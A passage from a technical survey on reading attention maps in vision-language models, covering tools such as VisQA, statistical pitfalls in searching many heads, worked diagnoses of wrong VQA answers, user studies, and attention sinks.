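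The k-number also jumps at its threshold. If the top box has 0.90 of the attention and the rest is spread evenly, $k$ is 2.8%. If the top box has 0.89, it takes four more boxes to reach the threshold and $k$ rises to 13.9%, while the entropy rises only from 0.19 to 0.21.

VisQA sorts k-numbers into four color classes with cutoffs at 12, 25, 50 and 99, and recommends starting with the maps below 12. The number of items a row can use and still fall below 12 depends on the row's length. It is four for a row of 36 boxes, one for a row of 13 words, and 69 for a row of 576 cells in LLaVA's grid. Since 69 cells are enough to cover several objects, an analyst applying the cutoff to a grid model should lower it.

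### From one row to a whole head

VisQA combines the k-numbers of a map's rows by taking their minimum, median or maximum. Suppose that in one head the row for "knife" has a k-number of 5.6% and the other 12 rows are uniform. The minimum is 5.6%, and the median and maximum are both 91.7%. Only the minimum shows that the head has a focused row, but it would be the same if that row belonged to the question mark instead of "knife".

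The median falls to 5.6% once seven of the 13 rows are focused, and the maximum only when all of them are. Jaunet and colleagues offer a choice of summary because the median and maximum hide maps in which fewer than half the rows are focused. The k-number of a single word's row is more useful than any of the three summaries to an analyst who already knows which word matters. None of these summaries shows which box the attention went to.

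VisQA also plots how a head's k-number varies over about 1,500 pairs of images and questions. A red bar marks the current pair, so users can see whether the head is behaving unusually on it. A head whose k-number is always high does roughly what a plain average would. For some heads the plot has two peaks because their attention is focused for certain questions and diffuse for others, which suggests a specialized role.

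Other tools summarize heads by how much attention crosses between text and image. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* draws LLaVA's heads as a 32 by 32 grid colored by the mean weight from text tokens to visual tokens. This mean can differ between heads because each row in LLaVA divides its weight between text and image tokens. In the cross-modal maps of the small VLM, every row of 36 weights sums to 1, so the mean is 1/36 in every head and can't be used to tell heads apart.

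Aflalo and colleagues built a similar grid into VL-InterpreT, with a menu of measures and an extra column showing each layer's average. They tried it on KD-VLP, a model that answers questions about movie scenes. For a picture of a girl running toward a couple in a garden, head 8 of layer 11 had the highest mean cross-modal attention. In that head, the token for the girl attended mainly to the part of the picture showing her, and "plants" attended to the plants.

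A high mean doesn't guarantee a sensible link, so the tool also compares attention with an outline of the object. A separate network outlines a person in the picture, and the tool computes the Spearman correlation between this outline and the attention of the token for that person. This correlation compares rankings, so it is high when the cells inside the outline tend to have larger weights than those outside. On average, it was below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in middle and later ones.

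Two things limit what this rise can show. The model receives each person's location from the dataset as input, so matching a person token to the right region is easier than matching an ordinary noun. Ranking also ignores how large the differences in attention are, so a map with 0.002 inside the outline and 0.001 outside gets the same correlation as one with 0.02 inside and 0.001 outside.

### Grids, lines and overlays

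Once the reader has chosen a head, VisQA draws its map as a matrix, with a row and a column for each token and darker cells for larger weights. Nothing overlaps, and every pair has a fixed place, including pairs with no attention. But the reader has to look up what each row and column stands for, and neighboring columns may represent opposite corners of the photo. A matrix also grows quickly. The knife question needs 468 cells per cross-modal map, while the same question in LLaVA would need 7,488. Jaunet and colleagues accept this limit for detector models, which rarely use more than 36 boxes. For grid models, they suggest merging grid cells into regions first.

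A second design puts the tokens in two columns and draws a line for each weight, with stronger lines for larger weights. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this design for text in *AttentionViz*, a tool for text-only and image-only transformers, because they expected lines to be easier to read than a heatmap for long sentences. For images, they draw arrows between patches. Drawing all the weights often produced "overcrowded, inscrutable results", so the tool draws either the strongest connections only or all those with weights above 0.1.

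Both rules can mislead. The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most nine can exceed 0.1, and a row with eleven patches at 0.09 each gets no arrow. The strongest connection may be only slightly stronger than the next one. Readers can also hide the special markers in a sentence, but the tool then rescales the remaining weights, which inflates weak links.

The third design overlays one row of the attention map on the photo as a heatmap. It is the easiest to understand, since the reader sees the object itself. VL-InterpreT can animate the question, showing one heatmap per word. But each picture shows only one row, so comparing 13 words in 20 heads takes 260 pictures. An overlay also omits attention to text, and if the software stretches the colors to fit each row, the heatmap for a word that hardly attends to the image can look as vivid as any other.

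These displays show one input at a time. To see what a head does across many inputs, Yeh and colleagues plot its queries and keys as points in a shared space, where a query and a key that lie close together tend to have a large attention weight. One screen shows a small plot for each of the 144 heads of a model such as BERT.

Queries and keys often form separate clouds, which makes the raw plot hard to read. Adding the same vector $v$ to every key fixes this without changing the attention, because every score for a query $q$ shifts by the same amount, $q \cdot v$, which doesn't affect the softmax. The tool can also multiply all queries by a constant and divide all keys by it, which leaves the dot products unchanged. After these adjustments, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2. The plots are good for spotting types of heads, such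 as those that attend to the next word, but the reader has to open a single sentence or image to check a particular link.

### Hovering and filtering

When the reader moves the cursor over a cell in the matrix, VisQA draws the corresponding box on the photo along with the detector's label, so the reader doesn't have to remember which object each column stands for.

When the reader clicks on a cell, the tool finds the heads in which the same pair has a weight above a threshold, and shrinks and fades the others. For "knife" drawing on the handle, only 20 of the 136 maps contain the pair, and perhaps two or three will pass the threshold. The reader can also click on a whole row or column, and the tool merges its weights by minimum, median or maximum before searching. In the expert study of VisQA, participants considered the heatmap and these actions the most useful part of the tool.

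*LVLM-Interpret* offers a similar two-way selection for LLaVA. For any head and layer, the reader can pick one or more tokens of the model's answer to see which image patches they attended to, or pick patches to see which answer tokens attended to them. The selection uses words from the answer rather than the question. If the model answers "yes", the reader can see which patches "yes" attended to, but not which patches the question word "knife" attended to. The patches are grid cells without names or boxes.

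### What newer tools offer

Newer tools cover more models but don't necessarily make the links between words and image regions easier to read. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens, which extracts internal values from 16 base models and more than 30 variants through one interface. Users name the layers they want in a settings file, and the tool stores those layers' outputs in a database. At its release, VLM-Lens had no direct support for interpreting attention, so users had to write their own code to match words with regions.

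*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) comes with a tool that draws connections between image patches, layer by layer, wherever attention exceeds a threshold. The tool converts each bounding box to the patches it overlaps, even partly, and measures how much of the network passes through the patches relevant to the question. It does not connect patches to the question's words.

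| Tool | Models | Text side of a link | Image side of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisQA, by Jaunet and colleagues | LXMERT and smaller versions | question words | detector boxes |
| VL-InterpreT, by Aflalo and colleagues | KD-VLP in the case studies | question and answer tokens | patches |
| *LVLM-Interpret* | LLaVA in the case study | mainly answer tokens | patches |
| VLM-Lens, by Sheta and colleagues | 16 base models | left to the user | left to the user |
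| The tool in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* | decoder VLMs | none | patches, grouped by box |

Of these, only VisQA links individual question words to named boxes without extra work, and it does so for a type of model few people now use. For a current decoder, an analyst can make the same kind of link by extracting the attention rows for the question words and scoring the boxes by hand.

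### Expected pairs that turn up by chance

A filter for "knife" and the handle searches many heads for a pair the analyst hopes to find. Suppose that none of the 20 heads had anything to do with knives and that each put its largest weight on a random box. One head would pick the handle with a probability of 1/36. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1 - \left(\frac{35}{36}\right)^{20} \approx 0.43$$

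The figure rises to 0.68 if the detector drew two boxes on the handle and either would count. In LLaVA, if an object covers 20 of the 576 cells, about 36 of the 1,024 heads would have their largest weight on it by chance, and their heatmaps would look convincing to an analyst who opened only those heads.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment with the same flaw. Researchers showed photos of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found regions that seemed to respond. The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with a BERT model whose weights are random. Without a correction, some of the model's internal values correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive.

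The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 heads and an error rate of 5%, a head's result counts only if its probability of occurring by chance is at most 0.25%. A random hit on one photo has a probability of 2.8%, so the same head has to hit on two unrelated photos, which lowers the probability to 0.08%. For LLaVA's 1,024 heads and an object of 20 cells, it has to hit on three. A few extra photos are therefore enough to rule out luck, provided the analyst requires the same head to be right every time.

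They don't rule out a head that attends to the same image tokens for every question. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) points out that in models with one token per patch, a few image tokens often get high attention whatever the question. If one of those tokens happens to lie on the knife, the head appears to link the word "knife" to that token, but it would appear to link "orange" to the same token.

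Two baselines expose such heads. A shuffled-word baseline keeps the box and reads the rows of other words. A swapped-image baseline keeps the word and reads the same cells in another photo, one with no knife there. With detector boxes, column 17 stands for a different object in every photo, so the analyst has to compare places in the photo rather than column numbers. Here are three invented heads of a grid model:

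| Attention | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" to the knife's cells | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| other nouns to the same cells | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| "knife" to the same cells in another photo | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Head A attends to the knife regardless of the word, perhaps because the knife is the brightest thing in the picture. Head C attends to the same part of any photo when the word is "knife". Only head B responds to both the word and the object, but a filter with a threshold of 0.35 would have removed head B and kept the other two.

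The other words should be nouns from the same question. Punctuation and words like "the" often behave differently from nouns, so giving the correct word more weight than them is weak evidence. To account for searching many heads, the analyst can take a few hundred questions and replace each correct word with a randomly chosen noun from its question. For each shuffle, the analyst averages the weights for every head and records the highest average. After 1,000 shuffles, a head passes if its average weight on the correct words exceeds 95% of these maxima. No further correction is needed, because each maximum is taken over all the heads the analyst searched.

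Sheta and colleagues use shuffling in a related way. They train a small network to read a property such as color from a VLM's internal values, and a second one on randomly shuffled labels. Their score is the difference in accuracy between the two. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the difference was small, though statistically significant in most cases.

VisQA's comparison function can serve as a swapped-word test for a single photo. It subtracts one map from another, so each cell shows a difference between −1 and 1. Jaunet and colleagues asked "Is the train blue?" and then "Is the train red?" about a picture with a blue train. In one head, the train's box attended to the color word when it was "blue" but not when it was "red". The two questions can differ in only a few words; otherwise, the maps' rows and columns no longer line up.

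Some scores have a built-in baseline for heads that ignore the question. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each of the model's 1,152 heads by its attention to the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions. A head that ignores the question distributes its attention the same way all six times, so its score is a sixth of its total attention to the panels, even if it strongly prefers one panel.

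They then checked the selected heads on a different task, which guards against a selection that fits only the questions used to make it. The model described each strip without being asked about a particular panel. The attention of the top 100 heads moved from panel to panel along with the description, while 100 other heads chosen at random showed no such pattern.

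## A worked diagnosis: why a model answered a question wrongly

Jaunet and colleagues used VisQA to work through a set of cases in 2021, and this is still the fullest published attempt to explain individual VLM answers from attention maps. The models were small even for 2021, but the write-up gives enough detail to tell which conclusions came from the maps and which came from elsewhere.

### The knife without a box

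The small VLM was more than 95% confident when it wrongly answered "yes" to the question of whether the knife is in the top part of the photo. The obvious shortcut, picking the more common answer to similar questions, doesn't explain the error because it would have produced the correct answer, "no". VisQA shows that "no" is correct for 67% of similar questions in GQA and "yes" for 33%. GQA is a dataset whose questions a program generated from people's annotations of photos.

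These frequencies rule out only the simplest shortcut. The model could have learned a narrower one, such as a tendency to say "yes" when a question mentions the top of a photo. A count over a broader group of questions would not reveal it.

The analysts then checked the detector's boxes. None outlined the knife or had the label "knife". Jaunet and colleagues concluded that the model could not give a coherent answer without that object, but this did not explain why it had said "yes". They searched the cross-modal heads for one that linked the word "knife" to a sensible box, and found none. In the head they show, "knife" attends to many different objects, most of them fruit.

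### Retraining with perfect sight

To test whether the detector caused the error, the team trained another copy of the model, which they call the oracle, on hand-annotated objects. On questions with rare correct answers, the oracle was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 20% for the original model. In one of the oracle's heads, the word "knife" attends to the annotated knife. A companion paper, *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (2021), argues from a larger study that uncertainty in vision is a dominant reason VQA models fail to learn to reason.

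The gap of 60 percentage points mixes two effects, because the oracle was both trained and tested on clean input. The oracle's list of objects and GQA's questions both come from human annotations, so the list should include nearly everything a question mentions. That makes the test easier even for a model that reasons no better.

A third model helps separate the two effects. The team started from the oracle's weights and continued training on detected boxes, a method they call oracle transfer. Like the original, this model has to work with the detector's errors, but it correctly answered "no". In one of its heads, "knife" attends to two boxes labeled as handles, both of which belong to the only knife in the photo.

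This result corrects the first diagnosis. The detector missed the knife as a whole but found its handle, so the boxes still contained useful evidence. The original model presumably had the same two boxes and did not connect the word to them. The missing box made the question harder, but the error also came from what the model had learned, or failed to learn, from noisy boxes.

The transferred model's "no" is weaker evidence than it seems, because a frequency shortcut would give the same answer. Only the link to the handles suggests that the model did more than guess. But heads have no fixed order, so the team had to find that link through another search, over all the heads of a layer. If the two similar handle boxes count as one target among 35, the probability that at least one of four random heads puts its largest weight there is about 11%, by the same calculation as for the 20 heads earlier.

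The paper reports no test in which the team disabled this head, so it is unknown whether the answer depended on the link.

Transfer to a usable model also loses much of what an oracle learns, according to *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (Kervadec, Wolf and colleagues, 2021). All the cases below use the transferred model, which answers 57.8% of GQA questions correctly.

### Uniform pruning and the shorts

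VisQA also allows an analyst to interfere with a head and run the model again. Uniform pruning replaces all $n$ weights in each row of the head's map with $1/n$, so the head's output for token $i$ changes from a weighted sum of the values to their plain average:

$$\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} v_j$$

In the worked example with three boxes, the values were (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), and the head's output for "knife" was (3.46, 0.54). After pruning, the output is (2, 2) for every word, including "knife". The head still passes on the average of the boxes' values, but it no longer ties a particular word to a particular box. Deleting the head altogether would give (0, 0).

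If the answer changes after pruning, the selection made by the pruned heads affected it. The change can't be traced to a single link, because pruning alters every row of a head's map. It may also come partly from disrupting later layers, which never received such an average from these heads during training. An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. The pruned heads may have been close to uniform already, which high k-numbers would show, or other heads may supply the same information.

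Jaunet and colleagues used pruning to check a link that looked right. The transferred model correctly answered "yes" to the question "Is the person wearing shorts?", a rare answer to questions of this kind. In a head of the first cross-modal layer, the box labeled "shorts" attends strongly to the word "shorts", and boxes labeled "woman", "shirt", "shoe" and "leg" attend to "person". Six outside experts who tried the tool all concluded that the model had found the objects it needed. One added that without good links at this point, the model could hardly recover and might rely on biases in the data.

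The team then pruned all four heads in that layer in which objects draw on words. In the heads that follow, where words draw on objects, attention became more diffuse and in some cases almost uniform. The model's answer changed to "no", the most frequent answer.

The expert had predicted this result, and it is good evidence that selection in this layer mattered for the answer. But the four heads lost all their links at once, so the test can't show that the link between the word "shorts" and its box was the important one. The question also has only two likely answers. If the model tends toward "no" whenever its processing is disturbed, pruning four heads in another layer might have had the same effect. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

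### Knives and pizzas

Another question was "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" The photo contains pizza but no knife, and the detector found no knife. The model answered "yes", the most frequent answer. It correctly answered "no" when the team asked only "Are there knives in this image?" and when they swapped the two nouns in the original question. Jaunet and colleagues inferred that the model ignores the first noun in questions with "and".

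That inference came from rewording the question and required no attention map. The analysts then used the maps to look for heads that might be responsible. The word "and" received little attention in any head, while "both" received highly focused attention in 19 heads, most of which connect words only with other words. With all 19 pruned, the model answered "no" in either word order.

The team repeated the test on the 34 questions in their evaluation data that contain "and". The percentages they report correspond to small numbers of questions:

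| 34 questions with "and" | No pruning | 19 heads pruned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word order | 62%, or 21 questions | 76%, or 26 questions | 5 |
| Nouns swapped | 64%, or 22 questions | 74%, or 25 questions | 3 |

When a model answers the same questions before and after a change, only the questions whose result changed are evidence of the change's effect. In the most favorable case, pruning corrected five questions and spoiled none. If pruning made no real difference and each of these five was equally likely to go either way, the probability that all five would go the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. If pruning instead corrected six questions and spoiled one, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 12.5%. The improvement is therefore at best weak evidence that pruning helped.

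Another possible explanation is that pruning 19 of the 136 heads makes the model say "no" more often in general, which would help on these questions if it had been saying "yes" too often. To rule this out, an analyst could count the "yes" and "no" answers before and after pruning, then repeat the test, pruning 19 randomly chosen heads instead.

### The missing hair dryer

The model answered "remote control" to the question "What is the woman holding?", but the correct answer was "hair dryer". "Remote control" isn't among the ten most common answers to this question, so frequency alone is again a poor explanation of the error. The experts noticed that the detector had produced no box for the hair dryer.

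In most of the heads where words attend to objects, "holding" had its largest weights on boxes labeled "hand", which is reasonable. Some heads also linked "holding" and "woman" to boxes labeled "television" and "knob". Jaunet and colleagues suspected that these boxes had led the model to choose a remote control as its answer. The model never receives the labels, so if the researchers are right, the boxes' appearance or position must have influenced it. When they pruned the heads that made these links, the answer changed to "cell phone", a more frequent answer.

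Pruning confirmed that these heads influenced which wrong answer the model gave, but not that the television and the knob were the reason, because it also removed the heads' links to every other box. Removing just those two boxes from the input would have been a more direct test.

One expert noticed that the same heads also had high weights on "is", the question mark and the two special markers, and took this as a sign that the model had "correctly transferred the context of the question". Special markers often receive a lot of attention whatever the text, so these weights are weak evidence for that reading. The expert's interpretation shows how easily a person can find meaning in almost any pattern in a map.

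### Where each conclusion came from

| Case | Box list, answer counts or rewording | Links | Pruning or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | no knife box; "no" is the common answer | "knife" draws on fruit in the original model and on two handles in the transferred one | a model with better training answers correctly from detected boxes |
| Shorts | a box for the shorts exists | the right boxes draw on the right words | selection in the first cross-modal layer affects the answer |
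| Knives and pizzas | no knife box; swapping the nouns changes the answer | "both" receives focused attention and "and" receives little | pruning 19 heads corrects the answer |
| Hair dryer | no hair dryer box; the answer is not a common one | "holding" draws on hands, a television and a knob | some of these heads affect which wrong answer comes out |

In the knife and hair dryer cases, the most useful fact was a missing box, which an analyst can find without opening a map. The links suggested what the model might have used instead. They also narrowed 136 heads to a handful worth pruning, which is probably their most practical contribution. No link established the cause of an answer by itself in any of the four cases.

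Current decoders have no box list to check, so the easiest step in these diagnoses is unavailable for most VLMs in use today. Because every part of the photo has its own tokens, no column is missing from the attention map when such a model misses a knife, even if the image encoder represented the knife poorly.

### Six experts and six questions

Jaunet and colleagues also tested whether people could use VisQA to predict the model's behavior. They recruited six experts in deep learning who had not worked on the tool. Each had a remote session of about two hours, which began with training and continued with six pairs of images and questions. The model's answers were hidden. The experts had to say whether the model would be right, what exactly it would answer, and whether it was exploiting a bias. The scores of each expert appear in the lead author's doctoral thesis, Jaunet (2022), in *Deep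 Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*:

| Expert | Would it be right? | Exact answer | Bias or not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

With six questions per expert, every score should be a multiple of one sixth, but 0.60 is not. It may be a typo for 0.67, which would make the average exactly 0.75. The VisQA paper calls the 75% for bias "precision", which would mean that 75% of the answers the experts called biased were in fact biased. The thesis calls it accuracy, and the individual scores fit accuracy, with 27 of 36 judgments correct.

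If the 36 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 59% to 86% around the 75%, and 45% to 75% around the 61% for exact answers. But all the experts judged the same six questions. If they had all agreed on each one, the 36 judgments would be no more informative about new questions than six, and the interval around 75% would widen to between 36% and 94%. The correct interval is somewhere between these two cases, so the study can't firmly rule out that experts would do no better than a coin flip on other questions.

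The team balanced the six questions partly by whether they thought the model was biased, an impression they had formed by using VisQA. This may have favored questions on which the tool is easy to read. The study also had no group of experts working without the attention maps, so it can't show how much of the 75% came from the maps rather than from the photo, the question and the boxes.

The main limitation the experts named was how VisQA selects questions. They wanted to switch quickly to similar questions and check whether a pattern seen in one case repeated.

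### What counted as bias

The correct verdicts on bias came from a rule based on answer frequencies, without any examination of the model. The rule groups GQA questions by topic and type and ranks the answers in each group by frequency. A model counts as exploiting bias if it gives an answer from the most frequent 20% when the true answer is among the least frequent 20%.

Under this rule, a correct answer never counts as biased, even if the model reached it by a shortcut. Jaunet and colleagues give a possible example. A model correctly answered "mirror" to the question "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", but said "no" when asked whether there was a mirror in the same image. They suspected a shortcut because "mirror" is the correct answer to the first question in 85% of cases.

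The rule also can't distinguish between causes of a wrong answer. It labels an error as bias when the model gives a frequent wrong answer in place of a rare correct one. The model did this in the shorts case, but the immediate cause was that the team had pruned four heads. A missed object or a misread word could produce the same pattern.

The split into rare and frequent answers comes from *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021), which used it to compare accuracy over many questions. The paper tested seven VQA models and three methods for reducing bias, and found that the models fail on questions about infrequent concepts. A large drop in accuracy on rare answers is reasonable evidence that a model relies on frequencies, but the split gives much weaker evidence about why a model gave a single answer. The experts' 75% therefore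 measures how well they anticipated a frequency-based label, which is only loosely related to how the model reached its answer.

### Do attention displays help people predict answers?

Larger studies with control groups have had less favorable results. Jaunet and colleagues compare their study with *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), in which 280 online workers gave 28,000 responses about an older VQA model. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer.

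| Test condition | Right or wrong | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 58.3% (always "correct") | 31.4% (most common answer to each question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People told the result after each training image | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Showing the workers attention maps as well made no statistically significant difference in either task. Workers who received feedback but no maps predicted success about as well as the VisQA experts, though the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. The experts' higher score on exact answers, 61%, is also hard to compare because some of their questions could only be answered "yes" or "no". Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention in a footnote that when they tried the tasks themselves, it was easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

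Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, investigated why such maps fail to help. They used a transformer and averaged the attention to each image region over all the heads of its last layer. People correctly predicted whether the model would be right 57.2% of the time without a map and 56.9% with one. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted a relevant part of the photo. But the maps were almost as relevant when the model was wrong (an average rank correlation of 0.31 with where people look) as when it was right (0.32). For example, when asked what kind of truck was in a photo, the model attended to the truck but answered "pickup", although it was a dump truck.

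The same team then added a second map of regions where the model was likely to make mistakes, from a separate network trained to predict the model's errors. With this extra information, which attention doesn't contain, accuracy rose by three percentage points to about 60%.

Two studies from 2020 are more encouraging. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 people completed more than 10,000 trials. Those who saw explanations were better at predicting the model's wrong answers (p < 0.0001), but not significantly better at predicting its right ones (p = 0.061). The overall effect can't be credited to attention maps, because some groups also saw boxes, relations between objects or text based on human annotations. Each group had only 15 people, and a test that treats all their trials as independent overstates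 the certainty.

In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank four types of question by how well a model handles them. For a transformer-based model, the final correlation between these rankings and the true order was 0.92 for people who saw attention maps and 0.61 for those who didn't. For an older model, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.76, respectively. Each group had only ten people, and both groups also saw the model's top five answers with their probabilities. Maps may help people form a general impression of a model over 100 examples even if they don't help in judging a single answer.

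None of these studies tested the links VisQA shows between single question words and named boxes. There also seems to be no comparable user study of attention maps from current decoder VLMs. The closest is *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which tested whether scores for the quality of a VLM's written explanations help people decide when to believe its answers. The participants could not see the image, so the results don't apply to heatmaps.

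Current models produce the kind of map that misled people in the truck example. Mann and colleagues asked PaliGemma "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about a photo of a dog wearing one. The model's attention was concentrated in a single area, which a viewer would probably take as a good sign, but it answered "no". They advise against using the sharpness of attention as a sign of trustworthiness in displays for users, because attention indicates which features a model retrieved, not whether it interpreted them correctly.

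## Why a large weight may carry little information

In the hair dryer case, one expert read meaning into high weights on the question mark and the special markers. Such weights can add almost nothing to the attending word. The token on the key side may be an attention sink, which attracts weight whatever the question. Its value vector may be short, or may hold information from other parts of the input. Conversely, a weight near zero between the answer and a box doesn't show that the model ignored the box, because the box's information can reach the answer through other tokens.

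### Attention sinks

Softmax makes every row sum to 1, even if no key matches the query. Suppose a head matches nouns to objects and the current word is "is". If all 576 cells of LLaVA's grid score 0, each gets 1/576 of the weight, and the head adds the average of the whole image to "is". A sink, an extra token with a high score for every query and a value vector close to zero, prevents this. If it always scores 10, it gets 97.5% of the weight here, and the head adds almost nothing. For the word "knife", a matching cell with a score of 12 would still get 87.8% of the weight, leaving the sink 11.9%. Clark and colleagues suspected in 2019 that BERT uses its separator marker this way and called the operation a "no-op".

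Image tokens can be sinks too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the same irrelevant patches of a photo whether the word is "knife" or "cup". The vectors of these patches have extreme values at a few fixed positions, and the marker that opens the text, a well-known sink, has extreme values at the same positions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the positions are 1415 and 2533. For a vector $x$ with $D$ components and the set of sink positions $\mathcal{D}$, the test is

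$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

and a token counts as a sink if $\phi(x) \ge 20$. A vector of 4,096 ones with a single 40 at position 1415 has a $\phi$ of about 34.

When Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to these image tokens, the model's performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens clearly lowered it, so the test could detect a loss. Location is a poor way to find sinks. On Pascal VOC, a set of photos with outlined objects, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens.

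An analyst can leave sink columns out of a heatmap without changing the model, but Kang and colleagues changed the model's attention itself. In selected heads, they moved 60% of the weight on sinks to the other image tokens, in proportion to their existing weights. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA from 62.0% to 63.5%. When they made the same change in every head, the model could no longer answer and scored zero on three benchmarks, evidently because many heads need a place for unused weight.

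### What makes an image token a sink

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, compared ten VLMs on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details that supplies a box around the queried object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside this box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In seven models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest. The language model seems to affect this share more than the image encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second.

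The sinks' keys all point in roughly the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. With $k_j$ for the key of image token $j$, $k_{t}$ for the key of the text sink and $\bar{k}$ for the average image key, the measure is

$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_{t} - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert \, \lVert k_{t} - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

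This number separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models. An older criterion, the length of a token's vector, did worse than chance in at least one model. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the direction causes the attention. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention on the image, compared with at most 9% when they used a random key of the same length.

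To clean a map, Zhang and colleagues shift each sink's key along this direction until it is no more aligned with the text sink than the median image key. They leave queries and values alone. In the first four models in the table, sinks hold between 24% and 76% of the image attention. In Qwen3-VL-2B they hold only 12%, and Gemma-4 is a special case:

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Images where the strongest token is on the queried object | Accuracy |
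|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.25 → 0.04 | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.34 → 0.05 | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.04 → 0.03 | 28% → 23% | 68% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.15 → 0.13 | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% |

In the first four models, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, which is why the paper calls the sinks' attention "borrowed". Part of this rise is expected from softmax alone, because lowering one entry of a row raises all the others by the same factor, so the largest remaining entry gains the most.

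The cleaned maps are better, but their peaks are still not reliable markers of the queried object. Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest image token lies off the object in more than half of the images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, cleaning lowered accuracy by seven points, even though the sinks held little attention to begin with.

In Gemma-4, most layers use a sliding window, so each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. In these layers, the text sink is too far back for the question tokens to attend to, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Unlike the sinks in the other models, these have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers. Deleting their columns from an attention map would therefore hide information the model uses.

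### Sinks that summarize the image

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found useful content in another group of high-attention tokens. These are sinks produced by the image encoder, typically three to five per image, and they have unusually long vectors. In LLaVA-7B, they receive an average of 1.13% of the attention from the model's output, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token and 1.27% for a sink that arises in the language model. Their vectors have extreme values at positions 982, 2494 and 3263. Kang and colleagues' test checks only positions 1415 and 2533 and isn't designed to find these sinks, so the two results can both be right.

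To see what the encoder's sinks contain, Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the language model in isolation and recorded the words it predicted from each. Across 300 photos of cats, the sinks produced cat-related words far more often than other image tokens did. The team also tested the model on 600 questions, giving it either only the sinks or only the other tokens. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions about a simple image as a whole, but it did better without them on questions about local details in complex images.

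If "knife" attends to a patch of blank wall that is one of these sinks, the head may be retrieving a summary of the kitchen. In that case the weight is informative, but the highlighted location is misleading. An analyst should therefore list the two kinds of sinks separately before removing any columns.

### Short value vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector before adding up the results, so a weight of 0.6 on a short vector can contribute less than 0.3 on a long one. Here is an invented row for "knife":

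| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch of wall | 0.60 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| knife handle | 0.30 | (4, 0) | 4 | 1.20 |
| plate | 0.10 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.20 |

The wall has twice the handle's attention weight but contributes only a quarter as much to the head's output. That output is (1.38, 0.44), and the handle contributes 1.20 of the first component.

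The last column is the correction that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed. For a key token with vector $x_j$ and weight $\alpha_{ij}$, they compute

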